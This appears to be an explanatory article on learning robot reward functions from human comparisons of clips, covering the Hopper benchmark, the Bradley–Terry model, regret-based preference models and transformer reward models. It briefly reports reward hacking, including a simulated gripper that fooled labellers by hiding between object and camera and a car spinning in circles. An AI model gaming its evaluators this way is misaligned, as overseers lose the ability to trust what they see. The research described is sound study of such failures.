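# Learning reward functions from human feedback in continuous-control tasks

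## Teaching a simulated robot by comparing its behaviour

Learning a reward function from human feedback is a way to teach a machine a task when nobody has a formula for doing the task well. A person watches pairs of short clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A program fits a scoring function to those choices, and a learning algorithm then trains the machine to score highly. Researchers developed the method largely on continuous-control problems, using robots, most of them simulated, whose motors accept any setting within a range instead of a few discrete commands. The method later became a standard step in training language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many robotics papers use the term "preference-based reinforcement learning" instead. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning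 from Human Feedback* (2023) that the two terms overlap, and they treat RLHF as the broader one because it also includes feedback such as corrections and spoken advice.

### The Hopper

One of the field's standard test robots is the Hopper, a one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot that moves only in a vertical plane. According to the *Hopper* documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains a widely used library of such test environments, the control program receives eleven numbers every 0.008 seconds of simulated time: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. These describe the robot's state. The program then outputs an action, which consists of three numbers between −1 and 1 for the torques at the three hinges. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, usually a neural network. A physics simulator computes how the torques move the body, and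 the cycle repeats for up to 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

At each step the environment also hands out a reward, a single number. For the Hopper it is

$$r = 1 + v_x - 0.001\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2)$$

where $v_x$ is forward speed in metres per second and the $a$'s are the torques. The robot collects the constant 1 for staying up, which means roughly that its torso is above 0.7 metres and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright. If it leaves that range, the episode ends. A Hopper that merely stands for the whole episode therefore collects about 1,000 points. The benchmark's threshold for success is 3,800, which works out at an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second.

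The sum of rewards over time is the return, and reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy with a high expected return. In the usual notation, the aim is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over whatever is random in the policy and the simulator. The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.995$, a typical value for simulated robots, a reward 200 steps away (1.6 seconds for the Hopper) counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The algorithm runs the policy, records what happened, and adjusts the network so that actions with better consequences become more likely. The Hopper is a small case. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a two-legged figure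 in three dimensions, has 17 torques to set and 348 numbers to read.

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in this set-up the environment fixes the states, the actions and how one state leads to another, but somebody has to write the reward.

### Why a reward is hard to write

The Hopper's reward is a weighted sum of measured quantities, called features, and the multipliers are the reward weights. A variant of the environment, the Farama Foundation's *mo-hopper*, reports forward motion, jumping height and torque cost separately, and the weights 1, 0 and 0.001 give back the standard reward. A large weight on height turns the task into jumping. A designer chooses these numbers, and the physics doesn't determine them. In the standard reward, for example, the designer made staying up for one step worth as much as moving at one metre per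 second.

Running forward is among the easiest tasks to score, but a backflip is harder. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a formula to reward one. Their final version multiplied the torso's backward spin by one plus small bonuses for height, for the power going into the joints and for backward drift. It produced a backflip, but the researchers judged it less elegant than the one trained on about 900 human choices between clips, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers made those choices themselves, and the comparison covers a single task, so the difference in hours is only an illustration. Still, it is hard to see from the formula why those bonuses, in those proportions, should describe a good flip.

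A plausible reward formula can also produce the wrong behaviour. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) mentions a simulated car that was rewarded for keeping up a high speed and learned to spin rapidly in circles instead of driving down the road. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that a signal of success or failure often comes too rarely to learn from, so designers add rewards for things that usually accompany success. A policy can then collect those rewards without succeeding, which researchers call reward hacking. Since 2023 researchers have also had language models write reward functions, as Yu and colleagues describe. This saves labour, but somebody still has to judge whether the resulting behaviour is what they wanted.

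### Why a demonstration is often impossible

An alternative to comparing behaviours is to show the robot what to do. In imitation learning, the policy copies recorded demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations would be good behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. Both methods need someone who can perform the task. A person cannot move as the one-legged Hopper does, and has no natural way to act out the movements of a six-legged machine. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) say that people also find it hard to demonstrate movements for robot arms with many joints, and aggressive driving manoeuvres.

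Demonstrating the desired behaviour was hardest in swarm robotics, where many small robots act together. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag explained in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) that the expert cannot take the place of a single robot, and usually knows only what the swarm as a whole should achieve, not what each robot should do. Even when good demonstrations are available, Kaufmann and colleagues note that many different rewards can explain the same demonstration, that a learner struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act.

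### Comparing two clips

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) ranked teaching methods by how much they require of the expert. Putting a number on every state requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting the robot's attempt, and finally saying which of two attempts is better.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known version of this method. In each query, a labeller compares two clips, each lasting one to two seconds and showing a segment, which is a short stretch of recorded states and actions. The labeller can choose the left or right clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". For the Hopper, the instructions told labellers to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if the two were about equal, the clip in which it was higher.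 Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in continuous control.

A labeller can judge only what the clip shows. Torques are not visible in video, so Christiano and colleagues dropped the torque penalty from the benchmark rewards they used for scoring. The camera angle can also mislead labellers. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene to help labellers judge depth.

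The labeller gives far too few answers for them to serve directly as the reward. Training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice, and a person saw only a tiny part of it. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) puts the share of behaviour that a labeller has to review at around 0.1%. Researchers therefore fit a reward model to the answers, a function that can score any state and action, including those the labeller never saw.

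The whole method then runs as a loop:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the program stores what happened.
2. The program picks pairs of segments from this record, at random or by some estimate of which answers would be most informative.
3. A person says which segment in each pair is better.
4. The program fits the reward model to all the answers so far. This step needs an assumption about how people choose, usually the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the odds of each answer to the difference in total score.
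5. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy against the reward model, and the improved policy supplies new segments.

Some versions go through this loop only once, or start from recordings that someone else made. Christiano and colleagues ran the parts of the loop at the same time, so the robot kept practising while the labeller was still answering.

### Environments and datasets

Four collections of tasks supply most of the experiments. The oldest is the set of locomotion tasks in OpenAI Gym, which run on the physics simulator MuJoCo and include the Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the Half-Cheetah (a flat, two-legged runner), the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. The DeepMind Control Suite (2018) uses the same simulator and has similar bodies, but keeps the reward at each step between 0 and 1, so the maximum score for a standard episode is 1,000 on any task. Meta-World (2019)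 has 50 tasks in which a simulated arm at a table handles objects, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, and researchers usually report how often the arm succeeds. D4RL (2020) contains recorded states, actions and rewards from tasks with the Hopper and similar bodies, mazes and a robotic hand. The sources of these recordings range from poor policies to expert ones.

These simulated tasks all come with a reward function that their designers wrote. In experiments on learning from preferences, researchers hide this ground-truth reward from the learner and use it to score the final policy. They often also use it in a program, called a scripted teacher, that answers the learner's queries.

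In the standard Hopper task, an episode stops when the robot falls, so a learner can pick up that falling matters even when the reward is hidden. Christiano and colleagues replaced these early endings with a penalty in the hidden reward, so that the robot had to learn about falling from the comparisons. A benchmark that keeps the early endings gives the learner information that no labeller provided.

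### Three ways of using experience

Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in which recorded steps they can learn from, and this affects how well they work with a reward that keeps changing. On-policy algorithms learn only from steps taken by the current policy and discard them after the update. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) is an on-policy algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO, 2017), also on-policy, achieves much the same effect with a simpler rule that removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much at once.

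Off-policy algorithms store many past steps, including those taken by older and worse versions of the policy, and learn from them repeatedly. Soft actor-critic (SAC, 2018) is the usual choice in continuous control. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows an action, and adds a bonus for varied behaviour to keep the policy exploring. It generally needs far fewer simulated steps than TRPO or PPO.

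Offline algorithms learn from a fixed dataset, without new trials. The critic may overestimate the value of an action that isn't in the dataset, and the policy can't correct the error by trying that action. Implicit Q-learning (IQL, 2021) addresses this by training the critic only on actions in the dataset.

A reward learned from human answers changes each time new answers arrive. Christiano and colleagues chose TRPO for their robots because they wanted a method that can handle a changing reward. An off-policy learner can handle one too, but its stored rewards go out of date, so the program has to rescore the old steps with the latest reward model.

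### Two lines of work

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Akrour's group and Cheng's group independently introduced learning from such comparisons in 2011. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had the robot perform, asked an expert to rank the performance against earlier ones, and fitted a weighted sum of features to the rankings. The program grouped similar sensor and motor readings from the robot's log, and each feature was the share of time the robot spent in one group. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the program also chose which behaviour to show next, and it reached a competent policy with a couple of dozen rankings on two small test problems. By 2014 the group's method also allowed for user mistakes, and a Nao humanoid robot reached a target pose after about ten comparisons in the simpler of two versions of the task.

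Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), replaced whole performances with pairs of short clips that began in the same state. They inferred the expert's ideal policy directly, without a separate reward, and used a program to simulate the expert. Sadigh and colleagues applied the approach to driving in 2017. They learned weights on features that the designer had named in advance, generated new pairs of trajectories to ask about, and tested the method with real people. The methods in this robotics work have only a few numbers to learn, so they can make substantial progress with a few dozen answers.

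In the same year, Christiano and colleagues instead fitted a neural network, with no hand-made features, to the choices of people who mostly knew nothing about the algorithm. They said that their basic approach was Akrour's and that their way of asking questions closely followed Wilson's. They changed the scale, moving from problems with about four degrees of freedom to simulated bodies with dozens, and to video games. A network has many more parameters to fit, and they collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had. Because each clip lasted a second or two, this took less than ten times as much human time.

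## From a choice between two clips to a reward

Fitting a reward model to people's choices between clips requires an assumption about how people choose. If that assumption is wrong, the model may learn the wrong rewards, however many choices it is trained on.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual rule goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons in 1952. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$ above zero, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

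$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item twice as strong as its rival therefore wins two comparisons out of three. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual next step, which is to set $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can take any value, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

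so the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

For clips, Christiano and colleagues took the score to be the partial return, the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r$ over the steps of the segment. For two segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ this gives

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

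Suppose the rewards in one clip add up to 2.0 and those in the other add up to 1.0. The strengths are $e^2 = 7.39$ and $e^1 = 2.72$, and the model predicts that a person will choose the higher-scoring clip with probability 7.39/10.11, or 0.73. A difference of 3.0 would raise this to 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A difference of 1.0 in total reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

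To fit the reward model, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions match the answers:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu_1 \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu_2 \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \right)$$

The sum runs over all recorded answers. If the person chose the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ if the person agrees with the prediction and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if not. An unexpected answer also has more influence on the next adjustment of the two scores, because the slope of the loss equals the gap between the predicted probability and the answer. That gap is 0.73 for an unexpected choice and 0.27 for an expected one.

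Labellers also make mistakes. If one clip leads by 10 points, the formula gives the other about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, and a single mistaken click on it adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, even when the right answer is obvious, so they assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. The 0.73 in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71. No answer can now have a probability below 5%, which caps the loss from any single mistake at about 3.0.

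When a labeller judges the two clips equally good, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are both 0.5. In the example, this gives a loss of 0.81, which would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the two scores were equal. Training on a tie therefore moves the scores closer together. If the labeller answers "can't tell", the program leaves the pair out of the data.

### What the answers leave open

Many reward functions fit the same answers equally well. For example, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount. The difference between the totals doesn't change, so the probabilities and the loss don't either.

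Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's return changes by the same amount. If episodes can end early, the constant can change which policy is best. For example, a Hopper running at 2.8 metres per second collects about 3.8 points per step under the standard reward. If we subtract 5 points from every step, comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same, but the runner now loses 1.2 points per step, or 1,200 over a full episode. It would get a higher return by falling over immediately, because that ends the episode.

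Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe the same effect in a maze where the robot loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. If it gains one point per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In their own small mazes, learning from partial return failed badly until they added a workaround. They suspect this is partly why researchers usually make all episodes the same length.

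Christiano and colleagues set the free constant by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead keeps the reward model's output at zero or above on the locomotion tasks, and reports that training deteriorates severely on some of them without this step. The free constant is a plausible cause, since the Hopper's episodes end when it falls, and ending an episode early can't increase the total reward if rewards are never negative.

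The answers also don't determine the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the lead of the better clip and makes the predicted choices more consistent. A labeller who sees a large difference between two clips therefore can't be distinguished from one who is very consistent about small differences. Researchers often multiply the score by a number that represents consistency, and have to choose that number themselves. A baseline in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses 0.5 for robot-hand tasks, which gives a clip with a one-point lead a 62% chance of being chosen. It uses 10 for swinging up a pole on a cart, which makes the same choice nearly certain, and 3 for everything else, which makes the chance 95%.

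The scale of the learned reward can affect which policy is best only when the algorithm also optimizes something else, such as soft actor-critic's bonus for varied behaviour. The smaller the reward is, the more the bonus influences the policy. Christiano and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the rewards a constant standard deviation.

A perfectly consistent labeller can reveal less than an inconsistent one. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is better than the safe action if a win is worth 11, for an average of +0.5, but worse if a win is worth 9, for an average of −0.5. A labeller who judges by outcomes and never errs ranks a win above safety and safety above a loss in both cases, so the answers can't show which action is right. Only the frequency of mistakes gives information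 about the size of the differences.

### Do people judge by partial return?

Partial return ignores the states in which a clip starts and ends. In one clip, a Hopper might lunge forward and be about to crash when the clip stops. In another, it might stumble, slow down and regain its balance. The first clip has the higher partial return because the Hopper covers more ground, but many people would prefer the second.

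Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of what the best policy would have achieved. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of state $s$, the return that the best policy would collect from there on. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[ \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n) \right]$$

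The first term is the most reward the robot could have collected from the start of the clip onward. The bracket is the reward it collected during the clip plus the most it could still collect afterward. If the robot made only optimal moves, the two are equal and the regret is zero.

When chance plays a part, the formula has to separate good decisions from good luck. Knox and colleagues therefore add up the loss from each action:

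$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected return from taking action $a_t$ and acting optimally afterwards. The difference $A^* = Q^* - V^*$ is the action's advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Taking a bet that loses money on average counts as a mistake under this formula even if the bet wins. The probability of each answer follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with negative regret in place of partial return.

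In the maze where every step costs one point, two clips might both start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In one, the robot moves towards the goal and ends three steps away. In the other, it moves away and ends seven steps from the goal. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret of the first is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

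To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted a dollar or two. The participants learned these amounts and drove the van themselves before comparing clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers were left with 1,812 answers from 50 people.

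Random guessing gives an average loss of 0.69 on such answers. The partial-return model reached 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, each with its best-fitting scale. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 57% for the answer people actually gave. The regret model fits better, but both leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. In a more direct test that held the difference in partial return fixed, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

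The regret model also did better when answers were scarce. With batches of 18 to 90 answers, its learned rewards led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model's did. With about 180 or more, the rewards from both models always did. However, the partial-return model performed this well only with a second set of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without them, its policies were worse than random driving.

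Knox and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited answers from people who choose by regret, a program can always recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Clips containing only optimal moves have zero regret and rank above all others, so the ranking alone identifies the optimal actions. Partial return has no such guarantee, as the free constant and the gamble show.

The delivery grid is very different from a continuous-control task. It has a hundred squares and four moves, and the participants had learned its reward in dollars. Calculating regret also requires the value of the best policy, which changes whenever the program adjusts the reward. On the grid, Knox and colleagues could approximate that value by combining policies they had prepared in advance. For a robot with many joints, solving the task again after every adjustment would be far too slow.

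### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, why do methods built on partial return work at all? *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Both models turn a difference between two sums into a probability. The partial-return model adds up rewards and the regret model adds up advantages, but the fitting program is given only the clips and the answers. If people choose by regret, the function it learns therefore approximates the advantage, even though the programmer calls it a reward.

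If the approximation were perfect, the best action in every state would score zero and all others less than zero. A policy could then earn a return of at most zero, and only by choosing a best action every time, so the mistaken reward and the true one would have exactly the same best policies. Learning can also become easier, because the robot gets immediate feedback on each decision instead of having to work out its later consequences. In tests on 100 small mazes, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

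Because the constant is free, a learned advantage may give the best action in a state +0.2 instead of zero, and the robot may then collect reward by going round in a circle. If the best circular path has a positive total, the policy will never finish the task, and if every circular path has a negative total, it will try to end the episode as soon as it can. Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned function as a reward with simply choosing the highest-scoring action in each state. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of these the difference was in the direction predicted from the circular paths' totals.

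As a partial remedy, they extended clips past the end of an episode with zero-reward steps, which moved the best action's score closer to zero in most states. A bias towards continuing the episode should do little harm in Hopper, where the task is to keep running, but it could stop a robot arm from ever completing a task that ends on success. All of these experiments used mazes and simulated answers that followed the regret model exactly. They show that the mistake can be harmless, but they don't show how often people's answers on robot tasks fit that model.

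### Other views of what people take into account

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a labeller may not know the best policy for a complicated robot. They assume instead that people judge a clip by adding its return to a rough guess of the return the robot would get afterwards if it kept behaving the same way. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, had proposed a similar model, called bootstrapped return. In their model, the guess reflects whatever the person believes, and they show that a program can still infer the person's goals if those beliefs are wrong.

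These models leave out the value of the starting state, so they can rank clips differently from regret as well as from partial return. The table adds a third clip to the maze example. In this clip, the robot starts two steps from the goal, steps away and steps back. The table assumes the viewer expects the robot to head straight for the goal after each clip.

| Clip | Distance from goal, start to end | Partial return | Return plus expected future | Regret |
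|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 5 to 3 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | 5 to 7 | −2 | −9 | 4 |
| Away and back | 2 to 2 | −2 | −4 | 2 |

All three clips have the same partial return. Adding the expected future puts "away and back" first, because the robot ends closest to the goal. Regret puts "towards the goal" first, because that robot wasted no moves. A person's answer would depend on whether they were judging the robot's position or its decisions.

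*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) criticizes methods based on the regret model for treating every clip as if the best policy had produced it, although much of the data comes from worse policies. The paper proposes recording which policy produced each clip and using that information to calculate regret.

By 2026 regret had become a common alternative to partial return. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats both as mainstream, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to chatbots. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the disagreement between the two measures by comparing whole trajectories instead of short clips. If both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, partial return and regret rank them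 the same way.

There is less evidence from human judgements of simulated robots. *PrefMMT* (2024) compares methods on locomotion tasks using 100 human answers. A method that uses regret to train the policy without a reward model averaged 71.9, and a standard reward model averaged 69.5. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and the methods also use different learning algorithms, so the result is weak evidence of how the labellers chose.

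### Teaching people to follow the model

Researchers can also try to get people to answer the way the preference model assumes, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with the delivery van. In the first, they showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use it. People's answers moved clearly towards what a model based on the displayed number would predict. This method works only if the researchers already know the reward, so the result mainly shows that people's answers are easy to influence.

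In the second experiment, two groups of ten people learned to calculate either partial return or regret, practised with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs of clips. Training brought both groups' answers closer to the model they were taught. Answers from people trained on regret produced good policies more often than answers from an untrained group. Answers from people trained on partial return did worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the fact that answers can follow partial return closely and still leave the reward undetermined.

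The researchers also trained people on the van and then tested them on a spaceship game with different rewards. Training on partial return carried over to the new game, but training on regret did not. This may be because the regret calculation was tiring, since people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people also already followed regret fairly closely in the new game, which left less room for improvement.

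The simplest intervention was to change the wording of the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but measurably towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards regret, but by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. These groups had only nine people each, and the statistical tests treated every answer as independent, although answers from one person tend to resemble each other. The evidence for the wording effect is therefore weaker than the number of answers suggests.

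In earlier work, labellers were told to prefer the Hopper that moved further to the right. The distance covered in a clip is the sum of the robot's speed over its steps, which is almost exactly the partial return, so Christiano and colleagues were already asking people to judge in the way the model assumed.

### Letting moments differ in importance

Partial return also gives every step equal weight, and the usual reward model scores each step without reference to what came before. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, dropped both assumptions. They argued that earlier events in a clip affect how people see later ones, and that a few striking moments can decide the choice. Their score for a clip of $H$ steps is

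$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t \, \hat r_t$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. The Bradley–Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss stay the same.

The system is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. One part reads the states and actions in order and summarises the clip up to each step. A final layer turns each summary into a reward and compares all the summaries to set the weights, which add up to 1. During policy training, the policy receives only the current step's reward, calculated from the last $H$ steps. This training doesn't use the weights, so the policy maximises a slightly different quantity from the one used to model the labellers' choices.

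Kim and colleagues answered the queries themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per dataset. They then used implicit Q-learning to train policies on existing recordings. The hardest tasks were in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and the benchmark itself gives a reward only at the goal. The table shows average scores. For AntMaze and locomotion, 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

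| Tasks | Standard network | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and Walker | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The transformer came close to the benchmark's own reward in all three groups, but its lead over the standard network varied widely. On locomotion, the lead came almost entirely from the Hopper. On one Hopper dataset the standard network averaged 11.6 and the transformer 84.5, while on the Walker the two were about equal. On the robot arm the lead was only two points. In the maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over, as one would expect if these moments decided the labellers' choices. Kim and colleagues also used 300 answers to teach the Hopper a double backflip, which a standard network failed to learn. They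 explain that the reward for this must depend on the number of rotations completed so far.

It is less clear why the transformer does better. The comparison with the standard network changes the use of history, the weights and the type of network at once. The recurrent network also uses history, with equal weights, and it barely improved on the standard one in AntMaze. Under the regret model, an advantage depends only on the current state and action, and the robot's position and velocity already show whether it is heading for the goal. If people judge by regret, a network without memory should be able to learn what they want, and the transformer may do better only because it learns better from a few hundred answers.

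Later studies have mostly confirmed the Preference Transformer's lead. In the *PrefMMT* comparison, it averaged 83.0 on locomotion and the standard network 69.5. A newer transformer that processes states and actions separately before combining them reached 88.3. However, *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that in a 712-step Hopper episode, the standard network's reward followed the jumps, landings and falls, while the Preference Transformer's hardly changed with them and instead rose and fell every 200 steps. The study attributes this to transformers' difficulty with sequences longer than those they were trained on.

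In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with labels from 100 crowd workers instead of a few experts. On two AntMaze tasks, the standard network averaged 25.6 and the *PrefMMT* transformer 48.6, so the advantage of looking at whole clips doesn't depend on having expert labellers. The advantage disappeared on a task where an arm had to close a window, with the standard network scoring 75.4 and the transformers 74.4 and 73.8. Yuan and colleagues note that the movement in this task varies little and that labellers hardly disagreed about it.

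Their own system combines four reward models to account for different people looking for different things. It reached 55.0 on AntMaze. On one Hopper dataset, one of the models seemed to specialise in stability and another in forward progress. The combination made almost no difference with ten labellers but a clear difference with 100. However, the system chooses the mix based on the clip, not on who is judging it, so if two people disagree about the same pair of clips, it still predicts the same probability for both people.

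All of these systems score each clip separately and then compare the scores. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for videos of robots, also drops this part of the Bradley–Terry approach. During training, its network takes both videos as input together and predicts which one better follows the instruction. On unfamiliar data, this raised the agreement between its ranking of attempts and the correct ranking from 0.33 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. This comparison doesn't produce a score for each video, so *Robometer* takes its reward from a separate output that estimates how much of the task the robot has completed.

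## Inferring weights on hand-designed features

A simpler alternative to a neural reward model starts with a designer's list of features that might matter and learns only how much the person cares about each one. The Hopper's standard reward also puts weights on hand-designed features, but here the program has to infer the weights from people's choices.

Let $\phi(s_t, a_t)$ be the list of feature values at step $t$. Adding these up over a trajectory $\xi$ gives its feature totals $\Phi(\xi)$, and the trajectory's score is

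$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi), \qquad \Phi(\xi) = \sum_t \phi(s_t, a_t)$$

where $w$ is the list of reward weights. The dot means multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results.

With features summed step by step, this score is a partial return. Designers can also define features of the whole trajectory, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning. In a simulated moon landing, for example, researchers have used the final distance to the landing pad. Such a feature lets the score depend on how a clip ends, but the score then no longer gives the robot a separate reward at each step.

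### The driving task

Sadigh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated road with two cars. The person judges how one car drives, while the other follows a fixed path. Both clips in a query start from the same situation and last five time steps, and only the first car's steering and acceleration differ. Sadigh's *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, lists five features:

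- closeness to the edge of the road, which rises steeply as the car approaches it
- a similar measure for keeping within a lane
- the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit
- how well the car's heading follows the road
- closeness to the other car, measured so that the danger zone extends further along that car's direction of travel than to its sides

The score is linear in the features, but it doesn't have to be linear in the quantities they are computed from. With a negative weight on the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, the score is highest at the limit and falls as the car drives faster or slower. A linear reward on raw speed could only favour driving as fast or as slowly as possible.

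### Updating the weights after an answer

Suppose the only features are speed and distance from the other car. Clip A scores 2 higher than clip B on speed and 1 lower on distance, so the feature difference is $\psi = \Phi(A) - \Phi(B) = (2, -1)$. For a person with weights $w$, A's reward minus B's is $w \cdot \psi = 2w_1 - w_2$.

If the person never makes mistakes and picks A, this lead must be positive, so the answer rules out every pair of weights in which distance counts more than twice as much as speed. On a graph of all possible weights, each answer rules out everything on one side of a line through the origin. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane.

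A clean cut is risky because one mistaken answer would eliminate the person's true weights for good. Sadigh and colleagues therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, with A's lead as the difference in scores, so that $P(A \mid w) = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot \psi})$. Weights on the wrong side of the plane become less likely but remain possible, and those far from the plane lose the most. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each candidate is proportional to its old probability times the probability it gave to the observed answer:

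$$p(w \mid A) \propto P(A \mid w)\, p(w)$$

In this example, the three candidate weight vectors are (1, 0), which weights only speed; (0, 1), which weights only distance; and (0.6, 0.8), which weights both. If they are equally likely at first and the person picks A, their probabilities change as follows.

| Weights | Lead of A | Probability of picking A | Times the starting 1/3 | New probability |
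|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.294 | 0.50 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.34 |
| (0, 1) | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.090 | 0.15 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.583, so that the probabilities add up to 1 apart from rounding. The clean cut would have given the first two candidates a probability of 0.50 each and the third zero.

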